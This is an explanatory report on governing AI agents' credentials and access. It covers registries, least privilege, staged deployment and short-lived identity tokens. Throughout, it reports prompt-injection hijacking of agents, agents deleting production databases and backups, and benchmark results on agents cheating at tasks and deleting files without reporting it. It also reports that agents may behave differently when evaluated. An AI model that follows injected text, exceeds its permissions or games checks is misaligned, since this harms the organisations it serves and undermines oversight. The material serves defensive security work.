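# Security governance of AI agents with access to infrastructure, servers and data

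## What it means for an AI agent to hold credentials

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Organisations use agents to investigate outages, install updates, deploy software and query databases. To do this work, an agent needs credentials, which are secrets or signed tokens that a system accepts as proof of who is calling. Common examples are the API key that a program sends when it calls another service, the SSH key that opens a session on a server, and the OAuth token that lets one application act inside another. Security governance of agents means deciding which credentials each agent gets, what those credentials allow, who is responsible for the agent and how to revoke its access. Most of that work falls on the deploying organisation, which runs the agent on its own systems, regardless of who built the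 model or the agent.

Security engineers worked out the basic ideas about credentials decades ago, for people and ordinary programs. Those ideas fit agents badly in a few places, as a routine job illustrates.

### A failed deployment, step by step

Suppose a web shop's checkout page starts returning errors after an evening software release. An engineer opens a ticket asking for a fix, and the company's operations agent picks it up. Microsoft gives almost the same problem as an example for its Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud systems.

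The ticket first reaches the agent's software, an ordinary program built around the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop this software runs. The software gathers its standing instructions, a description of each available tool, notes saved from earlier sessions and the text of the ticket, and sends them all to the model. The model returns text. If that text contains a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches its step limit.

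The model itself touches nothing. "The model never runs anything on its own" is the wording in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. What comes out of the model is the name of a tool and some arguments, "read logs" and "checkout service", say, and the deploying organisation's code does the reading. (For a handful of tools, web search among them, Anthropic's servers run the code instead.)

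The first problem arises when the agent reads the logs, because a public website's logs contain text that strangers typed. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the application. David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it, and has no separate channel for instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which words typed into a web form ran as database commands. Programmers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data separate, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have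 a fix of that kind.

Suppose the logs are harmless and show that the new release lacks a setting. The model then calls the tool that restores the previous release. To change anything on the company's servers, the tool has to present a credential. In Microsoft's product, the credential belongs to the agent itself. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, every agent gets its own "managed identity", so nobody has to store a password for it.

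The server then makes its own checks. Kubernetes, a common system for running applications across many machines, checks each request in three stages. Authentication establishes who is calling, and a caller who fails it gets error 401. Authorization compares the caller, the action and the resource with written policy, and a caller without permission gets error 403. A permission is a right to perform a specific action on a specific resource, such as reading one project's applications but not changing them. Finally, admission control can inspect the contents of a proposed change and reject or alter it, but it does not act on requests that only read.

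None of these checks examines why the request was made. If a line in the logs had steered the model towards a different tool, the server would still have received the same valid credential from the same caller. Security people call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. The term comes from Norm Hardy. His paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at a commercial timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file with the billing file's name. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler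 "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify which master's authority it was using for which file. An agent that reads a ticket, a log and a web page in one conversation can take instructions from more sources than the compiler did.

The damage an agent can do depends on its reach, which is everything its credentials let it read, change or delete, directly or through other systems. Reach is usually wider than the list of permissions suggests. For example, an agent that was never granted access to customer records can still get them if it has permission to replace the checkout program. The checkout service already has access to the records, so the agent can install a version that copies them out.

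The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that an actor should hold only the permissions its work requires. Jerome Saltzer's 1974 wording, which Seamons (2017) reproduces in lecture slides, covers "every program and every privileged user". Under this principle, the web shop's agent would be able only to read the checkout logs and restore an earlier checkout release.

Real products only partly limit what an agent is permitted to do. Microsoft's customers choose between a Reader level, for diagnosis, and a Privileged level, for making changes. A Reader agent that needs to restart a service asks an administrator and uses that person's permissions for that operation only. This is a sensible design, but the name "Reader" is slightly misleading. At either level, Microsoft assigns the agent a role that can close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the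 customer's top-level account for cloud resources. Anyone who manipulated a Reader agent could try to make it turn off alerts.

### Why an instruction is not an access control

A company that wants to be sure its agent never deletes a database can forbid it in the agent's instructions, program the agent's software to refuse any tool request that would delete one, or withhold the permission at the database server. These are different kinds of control, although people often discuss them as stronger and weaker versions of the same thing.

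An instruction is text given to the model, and it only makes some outputs less likely. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its programming agent, that written instructions "shape what Claude tries to do", while the surrounding software determines what can happen. Pirch and colleagues write that later text in the same conversation can override any security guidance that only the model applies. Instructions can also fail without an attacker. The agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a supplier of car-rental software, could afterwards quote the rule it had broken, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

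*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by the security firm Gray Swan AI and co-authors, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, Anthropic's results show an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark.

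This is real progress and a good reason to prefer a recent model, but the model is still not an access control, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 200 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. By contrast, a server that does not allow a caller to delete data will reject every deletion request from that caller, regardless of the number of attempts.

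Rules in the agent's software offer an intermediate level of protection. They are code, so text in a log entry cannot override them, and they can use information the server doesn't have, such as which ticket the agent is working on. But they may check only how a command is written, not what it does. A Claude Code rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code changes, doesn't block the same operation written as "git -C . push". Anthropic warns its users that a rule of this type "isn't a security boundary around the program".

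The agent's software also needs protection. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents and found that all four checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. They propose treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, and the agent's software as the kernel, the protected core that decides which requests go through. They expect this protection to hold even when an attacker fully controls the model's output. That seems the right standard for a deploying organisation too, and in most current setups only the server's own controls come close to meeting it. However, if the agent's job includes some deletions, those controls cannot distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones.

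### Neither a script nor an employee

Organisations already give credentials to scripts and staff, and they check both with access reviews, in which someone periodically confirms that each account still needs its permissions. Extending these reviews to agents, though an obvious step, works less well than one would hope.

A script's actions are fixed in advance, so a reviewer can read the code, list the calls it makes and remove every other permission. A reviewer cannot list an agent's calls this way, because the model picks each action after reading the results of the last one. Pirch and colleagues note that the same written skill, a description of how to reach some goal, can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. A change of model can therefore alter what an agent does without any change to its permissions, and a review of permissions alone will not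 detect this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

Staff access reviews may be the better model for agents, since employees' actions are not fixed either, but these reviews rely on assumptions about people. Employees commonly have access they never use, and this mostly does no harm because they do not know about it, have no reason to try it, or would hesitate to use it. An agent that hits an obstacle may well try whatever its tools allow, and it can make hundreds of calls before anyone checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, cautions that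 agents can outpace human monitoring and that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents.

A company can start twenty copies of an agent in a minute, and some agents start sub-agents themselves. If all of them use one key, the reviewer sees one account and the server's log shows one caller. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal, the entity that receives authorizations, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Twenty agents sharing one key are a poor unit of accountability because the log doesn't show which of them acted.

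An agent may also follow instructions it finds in text, such as an order in an error log to export the customer table. Phishing is only a loose parallel among staff, because an employee who found that order in a log would normally think it odd.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate the result with a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, a company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit log looks normal because every action came from a trusted identity. A yearly review like those used for staff might eventually have reduced the agent's access. It would have been more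 useful to ask David C's question at deployment, which is what the worst outcome could be if an attacker had direct access to these tools.

### Error, steering and theft

Harm from an agent's credentials has three main causes, which need different remedies. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between flaws common to all software, attacks on the model, and models that do damage without being tampered with. For someone issuing credentials, it is simpler to sort the causes by who was in control when the damage happened.

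Sometimes an agent misuses its credentials without any attacker involved, because it makes a mistake or does more than its task requires. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a server migration that Claude Code carried out for the founder of DataTalks.Club. During the migration, Claude Code ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and deleted the production systems and the backups. An agent can also overreach while appearing to do its job diligently. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots.

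In other cases, someone without the relevant permission steers the agent through prompt injection or a compromised tool, as in the procurement scenario. That person may be an employee. In the agencies' patching scenario, a company gives an update agent write access to the entire file system of its devices. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. Because the agent has permission to delete the logs, which patching does not require, it does both and may destroy evidence of an intrusion.

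An outsider can also steal the credential and use it without involving the agent. The joint guidance lists the common weaknesses that allow this: keys that never change, keys shared by several agents, and keys the organisation stores carelessly. A thief with a working key can call the server directly, which bypasses the model's training, its instructions and the rules in the agent's software, leaving only the server's own controls.

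A more robust model therefore helps against error and steering but not theft. A credential that expires within the hour seriously hinders a thief, but it probably would not have prevented the data loss at DataTalks.Club. Only narrow permissions limit the damage in all three cases, which is a strong argument for starting with them. They do not help much in working out afterwards which of the three occurred, because the server's log may well show a valid credential, a permitted action and the agent's name in every case.

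## Listing the agents and deciding what each may reach

Governance starts with a list, because a deploying organisation can't narrow the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about. It finds its agents, works out which credentials each one can use, and names an owner for each. It records all of this in a registry, which serves as the authoritative list. Discussion of what each agent should reach can follow once everyone is working from the same facts.

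### Finding the agents and their credentials

Agents that a company builds itself are easy to find because they have a project team and a budget. Others come from suppliers. For example, an update adds an agent to a help-desk product, an administrator switches it on, and nobody thinks of it as a new system with access to anything. Staff also set up their own agents, for example by running a programming agent on a laptop that already holds their access keys.

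A questionnaire will find some agents, but working backwards from credentials usually finds more, because the system that issues a credential generally keeps a record of it. The identity provider, the service staff use to log in, lists the applications they have granted OAuth access. Cloud accounts list their keys and service accounts (accounts for programs). Invoices from AI companies show which departments pay for a model. Few of these records contain the word "agent", so someone has to ask what each unexplained entry is for, which is slow.

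One agent can hold many credentials. In Help Net Security's short video *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the security company Orchid, describes an agent that onboards new employees. It connects to HR, the identity provider, ticketing, payroll and internal applications. Each connection uses an OAuth token, an API key, a service account or a borrowed human account. The company using the agent has approved it and the tool that staff used to build it, but nobody reviews those accounts, and their permissions accumulate. Katmor has a commercial interest in the problem, but an organization can check his claim by counting the credentials that one of its own agents holds.

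Agents that log in with an employee's account are the hardest to find, because every record attributes their actions to the employee. Activity at odd hours or hundreds of calls a minute may reveal them. Otherwise the organisation depends on people to report undeclared agents, and a short amnesty will probably uncover more agents than another scan would.

The owner should be a named person who can explain what the agent is for and has the authority to switch it off. When that person leaves, either someone else takes the agent over or it stops running.

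### A registry entry

Katmor recommends recording five things about each agent: its owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, its effective authority (roughly what "reach" means here) and its behaviour in use. That is a good core. It is worth adding the supplier and model, the inputs, the way to stop the agent and the date of the next review. For the web shop's operations agent, a completed entry might look like this:

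| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and purpose | checkout-ops-01. Diagnoses failed checkout releases and restores the previous one |
| Owner | Anna Lindqvist, checkout engineering. Deputy: Joe Marsh |
| Supplier and model | In-house software, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Inputs | Staff tickets; checkout logs, which contain text from the public |
| Tools | Read logs, read release history, restore a release |
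| Credentials | One service account on the servers; one read-only key for the ticket system |
| Permissions | Read checkout logs; restore any of the last five checkout releases |
| Reach | All of the above, customer details that end up in logs, and security flaws that an old release would bring back |
| Observed behaviour | About 40 runs a month, no calls to unlisted tools |
| Current stage | Restores need an engineer's approval |
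| How to stop it | On-call engineer disables the service account and the ticket key |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or on any change of model, tools or owner |

People tend to copy the permissions row into the reach row, which makes the entry much less useful. In this example, the permission to restore an old release looks harmless, but the old release may contain a vulnerability that last month's update fixed. The inputs row shows how exposed the agent is to prompt injection.

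A registry soon goes out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend periodically reconciling it with the agents that are actually running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not on it. A script can collect the active credentials from each system every night and compare them with the registry. Any active credential that is missing from the registry needs to be explained or blocked. If a registered agent shows no activity, it is probably no longer in use, and its credentials should be revoked because they are now useful only to an attacker. If an agent's live permissions are wider than those recorded, someone has granted extra access without telling the owner.

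The registry can keep an unlisted agent out only if the service that issues credentials, or the server that accepts them, checks it first. A company that enforces this check before it has finished looking for agents will break something, so it makes sense to spend a few weeks only logging the requests that would be refused. Even after enforcement begins, an agent using a person's account will get through, as will a sub-agent using its parent's key. The check works properly only if each agent has its own identity, and setting that up is a technical job in itself.

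### Vendors' agents and tools

Buying an agent, or a tool for one, brings in code and instructions that somebody else can change. *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* (Vakulov, 2026) describes a package called "postmark-mcp" that impersonated the email service Postmark. Agents that used it sent their emails as normal and would have seen nothing wrong, while the package copied each email to an outside server.

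The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call this impersonation "squatting". They also give a hypothetical case in which the component is genuine. A company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support tickets, and grants it broad access at start-up without reviewing its privileges. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on authorisation decisions made at start-up, the attacker can call account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

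The agencies recommend a second registry, for third-party components, and an allow list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies. The list should include versions because checking a tool's publisher at installation doesn't protect against problems in later updates. Vakulov recommends an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, tools and datasets inside each agent. Without one, a company that hears about a malicious package cannot quickly tell which of its agents use it.

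A customer buying a complete agent from a vendor should also ask where the vendor stores the customer's credentials, whether the vendor can change the underlying model without notice, and whether the customer can cut off the agent without the vendor's help. A vendor that cannot answer the last question should not get write access to anything important.

### How far organisations have got

Survey results suggest that most organisations are well behind in controlling their AI agents. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 73% of organisations are deploying AI agents or automations that need credentials. No more than 40% of them use any single control, such as approvals, audit trails or sandboxing. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* adds that 5% of security leaders did not know whether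 they had agents running at all.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports a sample of over 500 security professionals, 85% of them in the United States. Sponsors paid for the research but had no role in the survey design, data collection or analysis, according to Greene (2026) in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*. People who answer identity-security surveys are hardly a random sample, so the usual margin of error for 500 respondents, about four percentage points, does not strictly apply. The term "agents or automations" also includes ordinary scripts with a key, so the share running AI agents is presumably below 73%.

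In the survey's best-known figure, SANS reports that 92% of organisations fail to rotate the majority of their machine credentials every 90 days. Rotating a credential means replacing it so that old copies stop working. The figure seems slightly overstated, because it counts every organisation except the 8% that rotate more than three quarters of their credentials that often. It therefore includes the 59% that rotate fewer than half and the 15% that do not know, but also about 18% that rotate between half and three quarters. Still, at most of these organisations, a stolen key would keep working for months. SANS says organisations often don't rotate keys because they fear that a change will break a service and cause downtime. That fear is reasonable, and a registry reduces it by showing the team what depends on each key.

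Other surveys point the same way but deserve less weight. MSP Channel's *The emerging threat of identity-related breaches in 2026* reports that 33% of organisations rotate service account credentials regularly, though "regularly" could mean weekly or yearly. Good numbers on ownership are scarce, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, names "persistent governance and ownership gaps" as a main concern of its survey report. Vakulov repeats a claim that 90% of agents have broader permissions than they need, crediting it only to "reports". The claim may well be true, but it is too poorly sourced to cite in a board paper.

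### Whether an agent should have access at all

Once an agent is on the list, its owner has to justify its access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest first considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. If the job is necessary and its steps never vary, a script is the better choice because it is easier to review. An agent makes sense when the steps depend on what it finds, as in diagnosing a fault.

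The agencies then recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. They do not supply a scale. Applied to the web shop, the grading might run as follows:

| Action | Impact if it goes wrong | Likelihood | Reversible? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read checkout logs | Moderate: logs can hold customer details | Moderate: strangers write to the logs | No, once data has leaked | Allow after masking customer details |
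| Restore the previous release | Moderate: checkout stays broken | Moderate | Yes, in minutes | Allow with approval |
| Install new checkout code | High: the code can read customer records | Low | The code yes, copied records no | Refuse; the agent may propose code |
| Delete the order database | Severe | Low | Only from backups the agent cannot touch | Withhold the permission |

A read changes nothing, but it can be harder to undo than a deletion, because a company can restore a deleted table from a backup but cannot recall a leaked one. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the arrangements around it. The deletion at DataTalks.Club did so much damage because it removed the backups along with the production systems.

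Likelihood is the least reliable of the three grades, because few organisations know how often their own agents fail, and an attacker will deliberately look for the rare failure. Many risk registers multiply the three grades into one score, so a low guess for likelihood can give a potentially disastrous action a low score. It is safer to base the decision on impact and reversibility, and to use likelihood only to set priorities among actions of similar severity.

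*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 121 of them, or 3.4%, severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people post what annoys or amazes them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents fail. They do illustrate how an owner who sees dozens of trivial mishaps could wrongly conclude that the agent's mistakes are always minor.

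### Widening access in stages, and taking it back

The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which access and autonomy grow gradually and continuous evaluation determines when to expand or roll back. The web shop's agent could start on a test copy of the checkout system. It would then read the real logs and propose a fix for an engineer to carry out. Next, it would restore releases itself, with an engineer's approval each time. In the last stage, it would restore a release without asking, but only within an hour of a failed deployment. No stage would allow the agent to install new code, however well it performs.

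Each step needs a condition written down in advance, or the agent will move up because people have got used to it. One obvious condition is a number of clean runs, but that number may need to be larger than one might expect. An agent that fails in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a fault. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs, or more than seven months at 40 runs a month. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, so clean runs on the test copy should count for less than clean runs on real work.

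An agent should lose permissions faster than it gains them. The agencies propose rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the web shop's agent calls an unlisted tool, for example, the rules could limit it to proposing fixes again until its owner has investigated. They could do the same when its model changes, since a different model produced the earlier clean runs. The agent should have no say in these decisions. The agencies want operators or designers to decide when an action needs human approval, and they would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

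### How much the choice of model matters

Models differ widely in how often they cut corners. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without doing the task properly, or crosses a boundary to get it done. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example close to infrastructure work, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that speeds up software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

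OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If those rates held over 1,000 runs of a company's own agent, Astra would cheat about 8 times, either Claude model about 41 times, and Gemini about 628 times. These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, or 12 to 78 runs in 1,000, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little, but the gap between Astra and Gemini is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

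These cheating rates may not carry over to infrastructure work because the mix of tasks is different, and an agent has less occasion to cheat on a task with no tempting shortcut. The rates also don't distinguish harmless cheating from cheating that does great damage. Results vary between tests, too. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and found rates such as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus.

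Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

An agent's tendency to cheat also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team that shares notes.

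An organisation would do better to measure how often its own agent cheats, but asking the agent is not a reliable way to do this. The AI Security Institute found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can also be unreliable, and instead plants detectable shortcuts in a set of command-line tasks. A company could plant similar shortcuts in the test copy of its own systems and count how often the agent uses them.

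Models rank differently on Gray Swan's prompt injection test than on cheating, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with a 2.3% and 2.5% chance of a successful hijack within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For an agent that reads public logs, the prompt injection ranking may matter more than the cheating one.

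### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners have a much simpler rule, which is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they open their guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and special credentials for privileged ones, safeguards that an organisation following the rule would hardly need.

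It is unclear how many organisations already go against the agencies' advice. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on machine identities, summarises a 2026 infrastructure survey by Teleport, a company that sells access controls. The survey found that 79% of organisations were evaluating or deploying AI agents, and 70% gave AI systems more access than a human would get for the same task. The summary gives no sample size, and "evaluating or deploying" includes firms that have only seen a demonstration as well as firms that run agents in production. But even if the true figures are half as large, many organisations are doing the opposite of what the agencies advise.

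Taken as a permanent ban, the rule seems unrealistic, and operators who have decided to ignore it still need the rest of the guidance. It works better as a starting position, and the agencies come close to putting it that way in their conclusion, where they recommend beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expanding step by step. (Whether the law should forbid some uses outright is a separate dispute.)

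The rule also needs to apply to what an agent can reach, since its task alone can mislead readers about the risk. The agencies' patching agent could delete firewall logs, even though installing patches sounds routine. An agent that can only read disk-usage figures is a much smaller risk, even inside a power company.

An organisation that already runs agents in critical systems should grade their actions as it would a new agent's, and limit each agent to reading and proposing wherever the grading does not support more. If nobody does an agent's work by hand any more, switching it off could itself cause an outage. Its owner has to get staff practised in the manual procedure before switching it off, and narrow its access in the meantime.

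## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

Giving each agent its own identity lets a server tell agents apart. Short-lived credentials, which expire within minutes or hours, limit the damage if someone steals one. Most of the technology is mature, since large companies have had to identify ordinary programs for years. The parts for agents acting on people's behalf are newer, and some exist only as drafts.

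### Borrowed login, shared account or own identity

Joe Marsh, the deputy owner of the web shop's operations agent, could get it working in ten minutes by running it under his own login. He could also use a service account that the company's other agents share, or wait until the agent has its own identity. His choice affects what the agent can do, what appears in the logs, and how easy it is to revoke a credential or permission, which means making it stop working before it would expire.

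| | Borrowed login | Shared service account | Own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Everything Joe can do | The combined needs of all the agents | What this agent needs |
| Logs | Joe's name | The account's name | The agent's name, plus Joe's when it acts for him |
| Revocation | Locks Joe out too | Stops every agent on the account | Stops this agent only |

The revocation row matters most during an overnight incident. An on-call engineer will probably hesitate to stop one agent if that means locking out a colleague or stopping twelve agents at once.

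Companies that use a shared account for their agents usually do so for convenience. Carleton (2026) explains in *Workload Authorization Grant* that the person who creates an agent usually isn't the person who can issue credentials on the systems it needs. Nobody wants to file a request for every new agent, so they all end up sharing one key. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Such a key works for anyone who has it, doesn't identify the caller, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

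An agent with its own identity and an administrator's permissions is still dangerous, though it is easier to trace and switch off. An agent using Joe's login at least can't do anything Joe can't. Once it has its own permissions, a warehouse employee could ask it to do something that only Joe's team is allowed to do, and it might do it. This is the confused deputy problem again, and to prevent it, the server needs to check who is making the request as well as which agent is calling.

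### Issuing an identity to a running agent

To collect its first credential, an agent has to prove who it is, and it has nothing yet to prove it with. A starter password in a configuration file only creates another secret to protect. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying programs, avoids the starter password by relying on the platform the program runs on. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. On the web shop's Kubernetes servers, it would work roughly as follows:

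1. An administrator writes a rule. Any program that runs under the "checkout-ops" account, from an approved software image, may use the name spiffe://shop.example/agents/checkout-ops-01.
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", which has nothing to do with AI.)
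3. The operations agent starts up and asks the helper for an identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It sends no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and asks Kubernetes which account and image that process belongs to. This step is called attestation.
5. If the answers match the rule, the SPIRE server signs a certificate that ties the name to a fresh cryptographic key. The agent's software receives the certificate and the private half of the key.
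6. The helper fetches a replacement well before the certificate expires, by default after an hour.

The agent's software can now open a mutual TLS connection to the release server, in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Someone who copies only the certificate can't connect as the agent. Kasselman and colleagues note that proxies and gateways often end the encrypted connection and open a new one, so the server behind them receives the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. In those cases, they suggest that the agent's software sign each request separately so that the proof still reaches the server.

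Each time the agent renews its credential, the company can also check the integrity of the agent's software, its configuration and where it is running. The results can determine whether the agent gets a new credential and how long it lasts. If someone swaps the agent's image for an unapproved one, the next attestation fails.

However, attestation only identifies the program, not what is happening in the model's conversation. An agent that has just read a malicious log entry still passes, because it is still the approved image on the approved machine. It also passes if the supplier changes the model behind an API, because nothing on the web shop's servers has changed. The rule above would also give twenty copies of the agent twenty certificates with the same name, so a company that wants to know which copy deleted a file has to include a run number in the name or record it somewhere else.

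Not every system accepts these certificates. The web shop's help-desk product, for example, may require an ordinary account for the agent. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard for creating, updating and removing such accounts automatically across many systems. Booth and colleagues list it among the standards NIST is considering for agents, and note that it doesn't authenticate anyone or authorise anything. It is mainly useful here for keeping accounts up to date. If the company connects its registry to SCIM, retiring an agent in the registry can also remove its accounts from every product that supports the standard.

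### Acting for a named person

Suppose Joe asks the operations agent to restore the previous checkout release. With delegation, the agent acts for Joe, and the record shows both of them. An agent can also act for another agent this way. OAuth's standard procedure for delegation is token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. Token exchange can also produce a token that names only Joe, which the standard calls impersonation. Like a borrowed login, such a token doesn't show that the agent is the one acting, so whoever sets up the exchange should make sure the new token names the agent too.

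The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect agents to tools. Its developer guide *Identity assertion* describes how an agent at a company can get an access token in two requests. First, the agent's software sends the company's identity provider proof of Joe's sign-in that morning and names the server it needs to use. If company policy allows it, the identity provider signs a short statement that this user may use this server through this client program. The agent's software then presents the signed statement to an authorization server, which issues tokens for the tool, and gets back an access token. Joe doesn't give the agent his password, and no consent screen appears.

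With the technical details removed, the access token might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "joe.marsh@shop.example",
  "client_id": "checkout-ops-01",
  "aud": "https://releases.shop.example",
  "scope": "checkout:restore",
  "exp": "5 December 2026, 14:15"
}
```

In the token, the "sub" (subject) field identifies the person and "client_id" identifies the agent, as Kasselman and colleagues prescribe. Some systems put the agent in a separate "act" (actor) field. The issuer, named in "iss", signs the whole token, so changing a single character invalidates the signature.

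When the release server receives the token, it checks the signature against the issuer's published keys and confirms that it trusts that issuer. It then checks that the audience, "aud", is itself. Without this check, someone who obtained a token for the stock database could also use it to change releases. The server rejects the token if the expiry time has passed or if "scope" doesn't cover the requested action. (What belongs in the scope is a question about permissions in general.)

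The server should then look up both names and allow the restore only if Joe and the agent each have permission for it. This check stops the warehouse employee, but it is also the easiest one to leave out, because a server that looks only at the scope still appears to work. Without it, the two names are useful in the logs but don't restrict anything.

The authorization server makes different checks before issuing the token. According to the developers' guide, it should refuse a signed statement that it has seen before or that the identity provider issued to a different client. It should also take the permitted scope from the signed statement and ignore any scope in the client's request. This is particularly useful with agents, since a hijacked agent could request any scope. Anthropic documents much the same sequence for companies that connect their own servers to Claude.

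Joe's name in a delegation token shows that the agent was working in Joe's session, but not that Joe wanted this particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes a related limit of scopes. A scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the task or the recipient, so a server can't tell the email Joe asked for from one that a stranger asked for.

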